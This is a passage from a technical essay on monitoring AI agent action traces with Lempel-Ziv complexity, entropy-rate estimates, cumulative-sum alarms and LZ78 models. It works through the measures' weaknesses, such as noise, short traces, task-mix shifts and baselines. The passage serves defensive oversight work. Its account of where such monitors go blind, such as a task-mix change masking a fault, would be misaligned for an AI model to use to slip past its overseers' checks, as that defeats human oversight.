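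A third approach is to round the numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) describes training simulated robots whose actions were numbers between −1 and 1. Before compressing the actions with LZ4, the researchers multiplied each number by 100 and rounded down, which gives steps of 0.01. Coarser steps would have produced more exact repeats but hidden more of the movement. Rounding can also turn close numbers into different symbols. Here 0.499 and 0.501 become different symbols, although 0.501 and 0.509, which are further apart, become the same one.

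Neuroscientists have an alternative that needs no symbols, called Complexity via State-space Entropy Rate (CSER). It addresses three weaknesses of Lempel-Ziv complexity as a measure of brain signals. Thresholding loses information and can create false patterns. Reliable values need long windows, typically several seconds of recording, so brief events are missed. The phrase count also can't be divided exactly between slow and fast rhythms.

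CSER fits a model in which a hidden state evolves over time and produces the observed signal with some noise. The model predicts each value from the earlier ones, and the size of its errors gives the entropy rate. If the errors follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, the entropy rate is

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

so each halving of the error variance lowers the result by half a bit. The analyst first rescales the signal to a variance of 1, so that the result depends only on how much of the variation the past fails to predict. Unlike a phrase count, the result can be negative. In simulations by the method's developers, it came close to the true value within about 1,000 samples, while Lempel-Ziv estimates often needed far more. The analyst can also calculate the prediction error at each moment, and can divide the total exactly between frequency bands.

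CSER could suit response times or robot movements. It doesn't work for tool names because it relies on arithmetic, and there is no meaningful average of "read" and "edit".

### What a little noise does

Imagine a system that repeats one action for ever, recorded as 0000… The entropy rate is 0. Now suppose a fault in the log flips each symbol independently with probability ε. A reader can no longer be sure of the next symbol, and the entropy rate becomes

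$$h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

Logging errors alone produce 0.08 bits of uncertainty per symbol when 1 per cent of symbols are flipped. At 5 per cent, they produce 0.29 bits, more than a quarter of the value for a fair coin.

The same noise has less effect on a trace that was already irregular. A sequence of independent symbols, 11 per cent of them 1s, has an entropy rate of 0.50 bits per symbol, and flipping 5 per cent of the symbols raises this to 0.61. The gap between this trace and the stuck one shrinks from 0.50 to 0.32 bits, while a fair-coin sequence stays at 1 bit at any noise level. Noise therefore mainly hides loops, because it raises their low values towards normal ones.

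With more symbols, an error can also take more forms. If each error picks one of the other k − 1 symbols at random, errors add a further $\varepsilon\log_2(k-1)$ bits to the apparent entropy rate. For 24 symbols and 5 per cent errors, a stuck agent has an apparent entropy rate of 0.51 bits. In four of the datasets that Cho and colleagues analysed, the uncertainty about the next symbol, given the last one, was between 0.63 and 1.06 bits. A completely stuck agent with a fairly noisy log could therefore look almost as varied as a normal one.

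A short example shows how this affects the phrases. An agent alternates between editing and testing for 40 steps, E T E T and so on, which gives three phrases. Now the log wrongly records step 8 as a read, R. The trace splits into

E · T · ETETER · ETETETET · (the remaining 24 steps)

so one error has added two phrases. The R ends one copy at once. The next phrase copies the beginning of the trace until it reaches the place where the R interrupted the original pattern, and has to stop there too. After that, the program has an uninterrupted stretch to copy from.

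Swapping two steps can do more harm than mislabelling one. If the log records steps 7 and 8 in the wrong order, the same trace has six phrases:

E · T · ETETT · EE · TETETE · (the remaining 25 steps)

Cho and colleagues found the opposite ranking for another method, so the effect of noise on one measure is a poor guide to its effect on another. They corrupted a tenth of the steps in four datasets and measured how much of each trace still fitted their automaton, a map of which actions can follow one another. Random substitutions lowered the fit by 0.20 on average, insertions by 0.11 and swaps by only 0.04, because the automaton often allowed a pair of actions in either order.

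### Where the noise comes from, and the price of removing it

**Sampling temperature.** A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks unlikely ones. Two runs of the same task can therefore differ even when nothing is wrong. Cleaning the log won't remove this variation because it is part of how the system behaves. The practical answer is to record the temperature and build a new baseline whenever it changes.

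A dropped connection can make an agent repeat a call. Under Deng's rules the repeat becomes a V, so a bad network looks like careful checking. Merging a failed call and its retry into one step fixes this, but it would hide an agent that retries the same failing command fifty times. One compromise is to merge only the first retry and keep later ones as separate steps.

A timestamp or random identifier can make every call unique, just as a request ID can. Putting arguments into a canonical form, a standard version without irrelevant differences, prevents this. A program can delete timestamps, sort named arguments alphabetically and number the identifiers in order of appearance, so that the first customer in every trace becomes customer 1.

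Reducing values to a canonical form is risky because exact values often matter. In preliminary tests, *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that changing a single character in a value such as a file path or checksum could make a later action invalid. If the canonical form replaces every path with the word "path", an agent that starts writing to the wrong folder produces the same trace as before. Whoever reviews the alarms should therefore still have access to the original log.

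**Parallel calls.** Some agents send several calls at once, and the log lists them in the order in which they finish. Three different calls can finish in six orders. If all six are equally likely, each batch adds $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits, of meaningless uncertainty, which is 0.86 bits per call. Sorting each batch by tool name removes it. Compared with some other remedies, sorting loses little information about the agent's behaviour, because the agent chose the calls together.

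Any program or model that sorts actions into types will misclassify some of them. People can estimate the error rate by labelling a sample of steps by hand. A steady error rate distorts comparisons less than a changing one, because the baseline already includes its effect. An update to the labelling model could suddenly raise or lower every score, so the same version needs to label both the baseline and the monitored traces.

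A coarser alphabet reduces several of these problems, because confusing two symbols does no harm once they are merged. Merging cannot increase the entropy rate in bits, but it can increase the normalised score. If the analyst reduces Deng's four letters to "explore" and "anything else", the shares become 46.6 and 53.4 per cent. The entropy of a random ordering falls from 1.58 bits to 1.00, but the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1, so the score rises from 0.79 to almost 1. Scores from different alphabets are therefore not comparable, even for the same run.

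### When the users change and the system doesn't

An agent's trace depends on what people ask it to do. Suppose its coding tasks normally have a complexity score of 0.40 and its billing queries 0.20. If half of its work is coding, the average is 0.30. If coding rises to 80 per cent of the work, the average rises to 0.36, although the agent handles each kind of task exactly as before. A change in the mix of tasks can also hide a fault. If the agent became more repetitive at the same time and its coding score fell to 0.325, the average would stay at 0.30.

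The same thing can happen inside one window. An agent with one rigid routine, A B A B and so on, produces three phrases, as does an agent that repeats C D. A window in which eight steps of the first routine precede eight steps of the second has five:

A · B · ABABABC · D · CDCDCD

Nothing in the count distinguishes this from an agent that has abandoned its usual routine for no reason.

Data from Cho and colleagues suggest that the effect is large enough to matter. The same four language models worked on simulated customer service for a retailer, a telecoms company and an airline. A small neural network trained to predict their next step had an average uncertainty of 0.73 bits for the retailer, 0.84 for the telecoms company and 0.88 for the airline. Moving the models from retail to airline work would thus make their behaviour look about 20 per cent less predictable.

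Changing the model had less effect on which steps could follow one another. An automaton built from one model's traces could follow, on average, 96 to 99 per cent of another model's steps on the same kind of task. The researchers conclude that the tools, tasks and instructions shape this structure more than the model does. A screen for changes in the model may therefore have to detect the smaller of the two effects.

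Deng faced this problem when comparing traces from before and after the corrective messages began. The system's own instructions stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain any difference. But Deng acknowledges that the tasks may have changed over the same days, and that the user may have learned to work with the agent differently.

The main remedy is to keep a separate stream of traces, with its own baseline, for each type of task, such as coding or billing. The company then compares each trace only with others from the same type of task. This is easy when users select the task from a menu, but free-form requests need another classifier, which will make its own mistakes.

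Separate streams also leave less data for each baseline. A company with 1,000 normal traces and 20 types of task averages 50 traces per baseline, and the rarest tasks may have only two or three. It can pool similar tasks, but then a change in the mix of tasks within a group can trigger a false alarm again.

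## How short traces break the estimate

Many agent traces are too short for the normalised score to be a reliable estimate of the entropy rate. The theorem that links the two applies as sequence length goes to infinity, but Deng's traces averaged 8.7 steps and the longest had about 44.

### A nine-step trace

Take a trace of nine steps in Deng's four-letter code. Mateos and colleagues note that the phrase count of a sequence always lies between 2 and its length. With only four letters the maximum is lower, because a phrase can consist of a single symbol only if that symbol is new or the trace ends there. The four letters can supply four such phrases. The other five steps then supply at most three more, of two, two and one symbols. The count therefore runs from 2 to 7, and the score has only six possible values:

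| Phrases | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | E·EEEEEEEE |
| 3 | 0.53 | X·E·XEXEXEX |
| 4 | 0.70 | X·XXE·EV·EEV |
| 5 | 0.88 | X·XE·V·XEP·EE |
| 6 | 1.06 | X·E·P·XV·EE·XP |
| 7 | 1.23 | X·E·P·V·XX·XP·X |

An agent that repeats one action nine times scores 0.35, although its behaviour is fully predictable and its entropy rate is 0. Each extra phrase adds 0.18 to the score, which is more than the long-run rise from 0.69 to 0.79 that less orderly behaviour might cause.

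A stuck agent's score also depends heavily on the length of the trace. Its constant trace always has two phrases, so its score is $2\log_k(n)/n$. For a two-letter alphabet, this is 0.66 after 10 steps, 0.13 after 100 and 0.02 after 1,000. At 10 steps, the stuck agent scores higher than a very long trace from a source with an entropy rate of half a bit per step. Scores from traces of different lengths are therefore not comparable, even though the formula is meant to correct for length.

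### Which way the error goes

The score is too high for short, repetitive traces. A symbol has to appear once before it can be copied, so every trace needs a few phrases to introduce its symbols, however regular the behaviour is. These phrases may be most of the count in a short trace, but they make almost no difference in a long one.

A second effect raises the score for irregular traces too. The formula assumes that a typical phrase in a random sequence is about $\log_k n$ symbols long. But a phrase that starts after only i symbols has only about i places to copy from, so its length is closer to $\log_k i$. Early phrases are therefore shorter than the formula assumes, which increases the number of phrases. This partly explains why Lempel and Ziv's 16-symbol example scores 1.5.

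When the alphabet is large compared with the trace, the score is too low instead, as with the 1,000-token text whose score could not exceed 0.6. This can happen even when the sequence is much longer than the size of its alphabet. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues drew 500,000 symbols at random from 28,256 equally likely ones, for which the correct score is 1. The Lempel-Ziv estimate was only 55 to 80 per cent of the true entropy, depending on the draw. A trace of model tokens can have the same problem because the vocabulary is large and the trace usually has far fewer than 500,000 tokens.

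Published descriptions of the bias disagree because they concern different sources and lengths. In four test cases, including mammalian DNA and random strings, Aragón-Pérez and colleagues found that the count of a long sequence settles into the form

$$c = \frac{hn}{\log_k n} - \kappa$$

where h is the entropy rate on the scale from 0 to 1 and κ is a constant that depends on the source. Dividing by $n/\log_k n$ gives a score of $h - \kappa \log_k(n)/n$. They describe this as an underestimate, which it is when κ is positive. A constant trace fits the same formula exactly with κ = −2, and then it is an overestimate. Estevez-Rams and colleagues likewise found that the score came down towards the true value from above for the logistic map, in sequences of up to 100,000 symbols.

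Since κ is unknown for a new agent, an analyst can't subtract the bias directly. They could compute the count at several lengths and fit a curve, but a nine-step trace provides almost no data to fit, and Aragón-Pérez and colleagues warn that the result is very sensitive to the length at which the fit starts.

### The 1976 bound

Lempel and Ziv did prove an upper limit on the count for sequences of finite length:

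$$c < \frac{n}{(1-e)\log_k n}, \qquad e = 2\,\frac{1+\log_k\log_k(kn)}{\log_k n}$$

Here e is a correction that shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. If it were already close to zero, the score could not rise much above 1. For a two-letter alphabet, it shrinks extremely slowly:

| Symbols, n | Correction, e | Highest score the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.18 | no limit |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 9.4 |
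| 1,000,000 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.40 | 1.7 |

When e is 1 or more, the right-hand side is negative or undefined and the bound is uninformative. This happens for sequences of up to about 360 symbols with a two-letter alphabet and about 474 with a four-letter one. For a 27-letter alphabet, which researchers have used for English text, Estevez-Rams and colleagues put the threshold above 10,000 symbols. They note that the original derivation did not mention this restriction. With two letters, e does not fall to 0.1 until the sequence has about $4 \times 10^{50}$ symbols.

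(Aragón-Pérez and colleagues give e as about 0.4 for a million binary symbols, but their own formula gives 0.54.)

Even where the bound applies, it can be too loose to be useful. For 1,000 binary symbols, it allows up to 947 phrases, while a score of 1 corresponds to about 100. Simple counting limits the number of phrases to 501, because at most two phrases can introduce a new letter and every other phrase, except possibly the last, needs at least two symbols.

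### The highest scores do not come from random behaviour

A very high score on a short trace need not indicate disorder, because a systematic search can also get the highest score possible, as in the last row of the nine-step table. The agent in that row tries each of its four kinds of action once, then starts on the pairs it has not yet tried.

It follows the recipe that Estevez-Rams and colleagues used to build sequences of maximal complexity. For 39 binary symbols, their recipe gives

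0 · 1 · 00 · 11 · 000 · 101 · 0000 · 0111 · 1011 · 00100 · 01011 · 01110

which has 12 phrases and a score of 1.63. Such sequences stayed ahead of typical random ones at almost every length up to a million symbols.

In *Properties of maximum Lempel-Ziv complexity strings* (2018), Nunes, Estevez-Rams and colleagues compared these sequences with random ones. Flipping randomly chosen symbols in a random sequence leaves it just as random. But when they flipped 6 per cent of the symbols in maximal sequences of 100,000 symbols, the count fell to about 89 per cent of its original value. The count also fell when they removed the beginning of a sequence, because the pattern changes along the sequence.

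The result reverses the usual effect of noise, which raises the count of a regular trace. It matters little for long agent traces, which are unlikely to follow such a recipe for hundreds of steps. But an agent could follow one for nine steps by trying each of its tools in turn.

### How large the error is in practice

Tests on simulated sequences gave more favourable results than the bound. In *Estimating the Entropy Rate of Spike Trains via Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (2004), Amigó, Szczepański and colleagues were looking for a method that would work on short recordings of nerve impulses. They generated binary sequences from two Markov sources, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. The sources' entropy rates were 0.497 and 0.286 bits per symbol. At 200 symbols the Lempel-Ziv estimate was off by at most 8 per cent, while the standard method of counting short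 words was off by 22 and 24 per cent. At 4,000 symbols both methods were within about 1 per cent.

The 8 per cent figure depends partly on the exact phrase count. At 200 binary symbols, each phrase adds 0.038 to the score, which is 8 per cent of the first entropy rate and 13 per cent of the second. The estimate could therefore have been much closer only by luck. The researchers report errors of up to 14 per cent at lengths near 200.

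Aragón-Pérez and colleagues also tested simulated sources and report that the estimate followed the general trend of the true entropy rate with only 256 symbols and was almost indistinguishable from it above 1,000. However, they rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which removes any constant error and any error of scale. The result supports ranking long traces of equal length by their scores, but it doesn't show that the raw scores are accurate.

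In *Entropy estimation of symbolic sequences*, the most relevant study for agents, Lesne, Blanc and Pezard (2008) concentrated on sequences of 1,000 symbols or fewer. They generated 100 sequences for each of 500 settings of the logistic map, did the same for a Markov source, and compared Lempel-Ziv estimates with two estimates based on counts of five-symbol words. The 1976 Lempel-Ziv rule gave the best results for regular sequences but tended to underestimate the entropy of irregular ones. Some of that underestimation comes from their scaling, because they divided by the highest count they found among random sequences, and a typical random sequence has a lower count.

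They also explain that a regular trace contains less evidence than its length suggests, because each step is largely predictable from the previous ones and adds little new information. They propose replacing the length n with an effective length of about n times the normalised entropy rate. A 100-step trace with an entropy rate of 0.4 then counts as about 40 independent steps, and a nine-step trace at 0.69 counts as about six.

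### The scatter from trace to trace

Bias is the average error. Individual traces from the same agent also scatter around that average, and a formula by Amigó and Kennel estimates by how much:

$$\sigma = s\,\frac{(\text{score})^{3/2}}{\sqrt{n\log_k n}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score and s is the standard deviation of the phrase lengths. The phrases have to fill n steps, so if their lengths vary a lot, the number needed varies too. The standard deviation of the phrase count c is $s\,c^{3/2}/n$.

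For X·XXE·EV·EEV, the phrase lengths are 1, 3, 2 and 3, so s is 0.83 and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.74 phrases. This figure has little meaning because the count can only change in whole phrases. The formula does worse on the constant trace, where phrase lengths of 1 and 8 give a standard deviation of 1.1 phrases. An agent that always does the same thing always produces exactly two phrases in nine steps, so the real standard deviation is zero and the whole error is bias.

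The formula treats phrase lengths as independent draws from a bell curve. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues consider this reasonable because the phrase lengths in their test sequences roughly followed a bell curve. Lesne and colleagues call the assumption questionable and say simulations had supported it only in simple cases with more than 100,000 symbols. For agent traces, it is better to measure the scatter directly from many normal traces of the same length.

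### Fixed windows and other scales

The simplest remedy is to compare only stretches of equal length. *Monitoring Fetal Heart Rate during Pregnancy* (Signorini, Fanelli and Magenes, 2014) computed Lempel-Ziv complexity on windows of 360 heart-rate values, or three minutes of recording, using two-letter and three-letter codes. At that length, the 1976 bound does not limit the complexity for either code. This does not matter when comparing one fetus with another, because all the windows have the same length.

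Fixed windows remove the differences caused by length, but they leave the scatter and the coarse steps of the score. They also can't use traces shorter than the window. Deng's traces average 8.7 steps, so more than half would be too short for a window of only 20. Padding a short trace with a blank symbol would make matters worse, because the padding is perfectly repetitive.

A different formula can give better estimates at the low end of the scale. *Transfer Entropy Rate Through Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (Restrepo, Mateos and Schlotthauer, 2019) uses a version that becomes $c(1+\log_k c)/n$ on the scale used here and has the same limit as the usual formula for long sequences. For a constant binary trace, it gives 0.40, 0.04 and 0.004 at 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, closer to zero than the usual formula at each length. But on the nine-step trace with seven phrases, it gives 1.87 instead of 1.23.

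Hu, Gao and Principe proposed in 2006 to fix both ends. Their method subtracts the count of a constant sequence of the same length, then divides by the difference between the counts of a random sequence and a constant one:

$$\frac{c - c_{\text{constant}}}{c_{\text{random}} - c_{\text{constant}}}$$

After rescaling, a constant trace scores 0 at every length and a typical random one scores 1, but scores in between still change with length. A strictly alternating binary trace, which has three phrases at either length, scores about 0.07 at 100 steps and 0.01 at 1,000. Rescaling the count also adds no information, so a nine-step trace from a four-letter alphabet still has only six possible scores.

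### Surrogates of the same length

Comparing the trace with surrogates of the same length deals with the bias more generally. But a short trace may have too few possible orderings for any result to be statistically significant.

Suppose an agent alternates between exploring and executing for nine steps, X E X E X E X E X. This trace is perfectly regular and has three phrases. Five Xs and four Es can be arranged in 126 orders, of which eight have three phrases and none has fewer, so a random shuffle would have as few phrases 6.3 per cent of the time. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the test cannot detect even perfect alternation in nine steps. The other seven orders include XXXXXEEEE and XXXXEEEEX, which are orderly in a different way.

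Longer traces have many more possible orders, which gives the test more power, but individual results still vary. Restrepo and colleagues subtracted surrogate values from a Lempel-Ziv measure of how strongly one simulated system influences another. For two unconnected systems, the median result was correctly zero with 3,000 data points. However, they also subtracted the influence in the opposite direction, which would by itself remove much of the bias in this case. Individual results still varied, but the variation shrank as the length increased to 5,000 and then 10,000 points.

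### Pooling runs

A company with thousands of short traces could join them into one long sequence. The 347 traces in Deng's data have 3,015 steps in total, which would be enough for a fairly stable count, but that count would not measure the complexity of individual traces.

If an agent performs the routine XXXEEVEEV on 20 separate tasks, each trace has four phrases and scores 0.70. Joined together, the 20 traces make 180 steps but only five phrases:

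X · XXE · EV · EEVX · (the remaining 170 steps)

The score falls to 0.10. An agent that reliably follows a sensible routine now looks like one caught in a loop, because the pooled count also reflects how similar the runs are. The pooled score could be useful for checking consistency between runs, but it gives little information about any single run.

The fourth phrase, EEVX, also contains a false pattern. The V ended one task and the X began another, so the agent did not move from verifying to exploring within a task. Deng's pooled data would contain 346 such joins among 3,014 neighbouring pairs, so pooling would create more than one pair in nine.

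An analyst can avoid false pairs by ending the current phrase at every join while still allowing copies from earlier runs, but every run then adds at least one phrase. The 20 identical routines produce 23 phrases this way and score 0.48, mostly because of the joins.

Aragón-Pérez and colleagues prove that the count of two joined sequences never exceeds the sum of their separate counts, so pooling runs can lower the total count but not raise it. The order of the runs can still change the total, so an analyst should try several orders.

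### Match lengths

Phrase counting uses the length of a copy only at the points where a phrase begins. Match-length estimators measure it at every step. After the first i symbols, the program finds the shortest upcoming string that does not occur in those i symbols, and records its length, $\Lambda_i$. For a random source this length is about $\log_k i$, and for a more predictable one it is longer. One version of the estimate is therefore

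$$\hat h = \left[\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\Lambda_i}{\log_k(i+1)}\right]^{-1}$$

This estimate changes more smoothly than a phrase count and adjusts for the small amount of text available early on, but it can't make up for the missing text. For nine identical steps in a four-letter alphabet, it gives 0.31, hardly better than 0.35. Steps near the start have little earlier text to match against, and matches near the end are cut off when the trace stops. The measurements also overlap, so nine steps provide far fewer than eight independent ones.

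Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock (2008), in *Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series*, compared four estimators from the Lempel-Ziv family with word counting and with context-tree weighting, which averages the predictions of many models with different lengths of memory. An analyst with a few hundred steps per trace has several such alternatives to the phrase count. (The block decomposition method, which looks up short strings in a precomputed table of complexity values, is another.)

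### Small Markov models

A model that predicts each action from the previous one is cruder than Lempel-Ziv complexity, but it can learn from many short runs without joining them. The analyst counts how often one action follows another within runs, as Deng did for the four letters.

Lesne and colleagues give a rule for how much data such counts need. For words of m symbols from an alphabet of k symbols, the sequence length times the normalised entropy rate should be at least $m k^m$. With four symbols and an entropy rate of 0.69, pairs need about 46 steps and triples about 280. With an entropy rate of 0.5, pairs need 576 steps for 12 tools and about 7,000 for 42 tools. They suggest the true requirement may be less strict, since many of the possible words hardly ever occur.

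By this rule, a trace of average length in Deng's dataset is too short to support its own model, but the whole dataset is easily large enough to support a model for pairs of steps. Even with the whole dataset, estimates for rare events are uncertain. It contains only 99 V steps, so the estimated 1.1 per cent chance that one V follows another comes from a single case.

A model of normal behaviour can give even a nine-step run a useful score, the average surprise of its steps. If the model gives a step probability $p$, the step's surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits. Deng's average is about 1.38 bits. In the alternating run XEXEXEXEX, each switch has a probability of 20 to 23 per cent, so the average surprise is 2.2 bits and the run looks unusual. Nine Es in a row have an average surprise of only 0.56 bits because the step after an E is usually another E. To catch that loop, an alarm would have to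 flag unusually low surprise as well.

The model also has no memory beyond one step. Schürmann and Grassberger, in *Entropy estimation*, explain that counts of short words miss longer correlations and so tend to overestimate the entropy rate. Careless counting of longer words tends to underestimate it. Lempel-Ziv methods do better because they follow a long pattern only where it recurs, but few long patterns recur in a short trace.

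### When not to compute it

The minimum trace length depends on the change the screen is meant to detect. The table below uses Deng's four-letter code to compare a stuck agent, a normal one at 0.69 and a disordered one at 0.79. The counts for the normal and disordered agents are approximate because they come from the long-run formula. The scatter comes from Amigó and Kennel's formula, assuming that phrase lengths have a standard deviation of two symbols.

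| Steps | Stuck | Normal | Disordered | Scatter of the normal count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2 | 21 | 24 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 2 | 77 | 88 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 138 | 159 | 3.3 |

At 50 steps, a stuck agent's trace has 10 fewer phrases than a normal one, a gap of about six times the scatter. This leaves some room for errors in the scatter formula and for loops of several actions, which produce a few more phrases. A disordered agent's trace has only two more phrases than a normal one at 50 steps, which is about the size of the scatter. At 500 steps it has 11 more, or four times the scatter.

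A reasonable rule is not to compute Lempel-Ziv complexity on a single trace of fewer than about 50 steps. Between 50 and 500 steps, it can be used to look for loops if the baseline has the same window length and alphabet. Looking for lost order takes at least 500 steps or $k^2$ steps, whichever is larger, where $k$ is the alphabet size. With 12 tools, $k^2$ is only 144, so the minimum is 500 steps, but with 42 tools it is 1,764. Below $k^2$ steps, copies in a random sequence are typically shorter than two symbols, so the count mostly reflects which actions recur and hardly their order. Reading the score as an entropy rate calls for several thousand steps from a small alphabet.

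Under this rule, the measure is unsuitable for almost all of Deng's traces. Cho and colleagues describe runs of tens to hundreds of steps as typical for agents. Runs of that length are often enough to detect a loop, but seldom enough to detect a loss of order. For shorter runs, counting how many times in a row an agent makes the same call is simpler and more reliable.

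## Setting a baseline and an alarm

To decide when to interrupt an agent, a company needs a phrase count, a record of what is normal, and a rule for how far behaviour can move from normal.

### From phrase counts to an alarm

The company first chooses a window length. Longer windows give steadier counts but delay the alarm, and windows of fewer than about 50 steps are too short even for detecting loops. Suppose it chooses 100 steps and cuts each trace into consecutive, non-overlapping windows.

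Next, the screen counts the phrases in windows from runs that somebody has checked and found normal. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of these counts form the baseline. Each type of task needs its own baseline, or a change in the mix of tasks will look like a change in the agent. For an agent described by Deng's four-letter code, a rough estimate of the mean is 21 phrases per 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

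Each new window then gets a score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

$$z_t = \frac{c_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The company could flag every window that scores above 3, say, but a mild change might last for weeks without producing one. The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the scores up instead:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - a), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

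The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Subtracting the allowance $a$ at every window keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The sum never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later change and hide it.

With a = 0.5 and h = 5, a steady shift of two standard deviations adds 1.5 to the sum each window. The sum goes 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6, and the alarm goes off at the fourth window. A steady shift of one standard deviation adds only 0.5 each window, so the sum reaches exactly 5 at the tenth window and the alarm goes off at the eleventh.

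Real counts are less steady. Here is an agent that begins to lose its usual order at the third window:

| Window | Phrases | z | Sum, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 20 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 25 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 23 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 26 | 2.6 | 5.4 |

The alarm goes off at the sixth window, although no single window scored as high as 3. A disordered agent in Deng's code averages about 24 phrases per 100 steps, which adds 1.1 per window and triggers the alarm at the fifth window, after 500 steps. A single long window would need about as many steps, so the rule saves little data.

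### Why the thresholds must be two-sided

The sum in the table responds only to extra phrases. An agent stuck on one action produces two phrases in 100 steps and scores −10, and the sum stays at zero for as long as the loop lasts. To catch loops, the company needs a second sum for missing phrases:

$$S^-_t = \max(0,\; S^-_{t-1} - z_t - a)$$

The stuck agent takes this sum to 9.5 in its first full window.

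Watching both directions roughly doubles the number of false alarms if the two thresholds are equal, but the thresholds can differ. Loops change the count much more than lost order does, so the company can set the lower sum's threshold at 8, for example, and still catch the stuck agent in one window.

### Delay and false alarms

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to reach. In the table below, a is 0.5 and both sums use the same h. The last column is approximate and assumes that normal scores are independent and follow a bell curve.

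| Threshold, h | Alarm after a steady shift of 2 | Alarm after a steady shift of 1 | Normal windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3rd window | 7th window | 60 |
| 4 | 3rd window | 9th window | 170 |
| 5 | 4th window | 11th window | 470 |
| 8 | 6th window | 17th window | 9,600 |

The cumulative sum detects small, lasting changes much faster than flagging any single window more than three standard deviations from the mean. The single-window rule gives a false alarm about every 370 windows, but it takes 44 windows on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

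An inaccurate baseline is one of several things that can make the last column too optimistic. With 50 normal windows, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.14 standard deviations. If it is too low by that amount, every normal window scores 0.14 too high, and the upper sum gives about three times as many false alarms.

Overlapping windows are a bigger problem, because the rule treats each score as fresh evidence even when neighbouring windows share most of their steps. Moving a 100-step window forward by only 10 steps at a time produces scores ten times as often, but each window shares 90 steps with the one before. Suppose that one stretch of 100 steps scores 2 by chance and everything around it is average. With separate windows, this stretch adds 1.5 to the sum, which then falls back. With overlapping windows, the scores climb through 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and so on, and by the time the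 window fully covers the stretch, the sum has reached 6.4 and set off the alarm.

Scores from windows that don't overlap can also be correlated, for instance when one hard task fills ten windows in a row. If an agent follows exactly the same routine every time, σ is zero and its z-scores are undefined.

Setting the threshold by experiment is therefore safer. The company runs the whole procedure, with the same windows and overlap, on normal traces held out of the baseline, and picks the h that gives a tolerable number of false alarms. It also has to decide when to reset the sums. Resetting them at the start of each run helps to find individual runs that go wrong, while carrying them over helps to find a lasting change in the system, such as the effect of a model update.

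### Asking whether behaviour is unfamiliar

The phrase count ignores which actions make up a pattern. An agent that alternates between reading and editing has the same count as one that alternates between deleting and uploading. To notice the difference, the company needs a model of its agent's normal behaviour, which it can build with LZ78, the 1978 Lempel-Ziv method.

Siboni and Cohen build the model as a tree. The root starts with one branch for each of the k symbols. The program cuts the normal traces into phrases by the LZ78 rule and follows each phrase down the tree to a leaf, then adds k branches to that leaf. Common patterns therefore end up with many leaves beneath them. The probability of moving from a node to one of its children is the share of the node's leaves that lie under that child.

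Their example trains the tree on aabdbbacbbda, which has eight phrases and gives 28 leaves. To find the probability of the new sequence bdca, start at the root. Ten of the 28 leaves lie under b, and one of those ten is d, so bd has a probability of 1/28. Since d is a leaf, the program goes back to the root for the next symbol. Four of the 28 leaves lie under c, and one of those four is a, which gives 1/28 again. The probability of the whole sequence is

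$$Q(\text{bdca}) = \left(\frac{1}{28}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{784}$$

The score of a trace is its average surprise per symbol, $-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 Q$. Here it is 2.40 bits, which is worse than the 2 bits from guessing uniformly among four letters. The sequence bacd has the same four letters and the same phrase count, but it scores only 1.70 bits because the training text contains the string bac.

Sagan and Weissman (2024), in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, place this tree in a larger family of models. In one convenient group, the probability of symbol s after a given context is

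$$\frac{N_s + \gamma}{N + \gamma k}$$

where N is the number of times a symbol has followed that context, $N_s$ is the number of times it was s, and γ is a small constant that keeps unseen symbols from getting a probability of zero. The tree above corresponds to γ = 1/(k − 1). They prove that when such a model learns from a sequence while predicting it, its average surprise approaches the sequence's LZ78 code length per symbol. The score then measures complexity again. It measures unfamiliarity only if the tree comes from other, normal traces and stays fixed.

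### Tests on network traffic and software logs

Siboni and Cohen tested their tree on botnets, networks of hijacked computers that take orders from an attacker's server. An internet security company gave them about three hours of web traffic from 2009, containing 3.7 million transactions. They grouped the transactions between each computer and each server into a series called a flow, which gave 19,164 normal flows and 65 hostile ones. As symbols, they used the time gaps between transactions, rounded to a fixed set of levels.

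When the threshold was low enough to catch every hostile flow, testing one short sequence per flow gave false alarms on 11.75 per cent of normal flows. Splitting each flow into stretches of ten symbols and taking a majority vote reduced this to 2.3 per cent. In a separate test of traffic seen from the servers' side, the tree caught every hostile flow with 3.5 per cent false alarms, and a random hostile flow had a 0.998 chance of looking more suspicious than a random normal one.

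These are strong results, but the researchers chose the thresholds knowing which flows were hostile, and there were at most 65 to catch. Hostile flows were also rare. Across the full dataset, a 2.3 per cent false-alarm rate would mean about 445 false alarms, compared with 65 hostile flows.

Two smaller tests compared whole distributions of patterns instead of scoring single sequences. One test sorted a web browser's requests to the operating system into seven types. It took its baseline from four hours of normal use, then compared two-minute segments with that baseline. The patterns changed sharply while a malicious program called Zeus was active.

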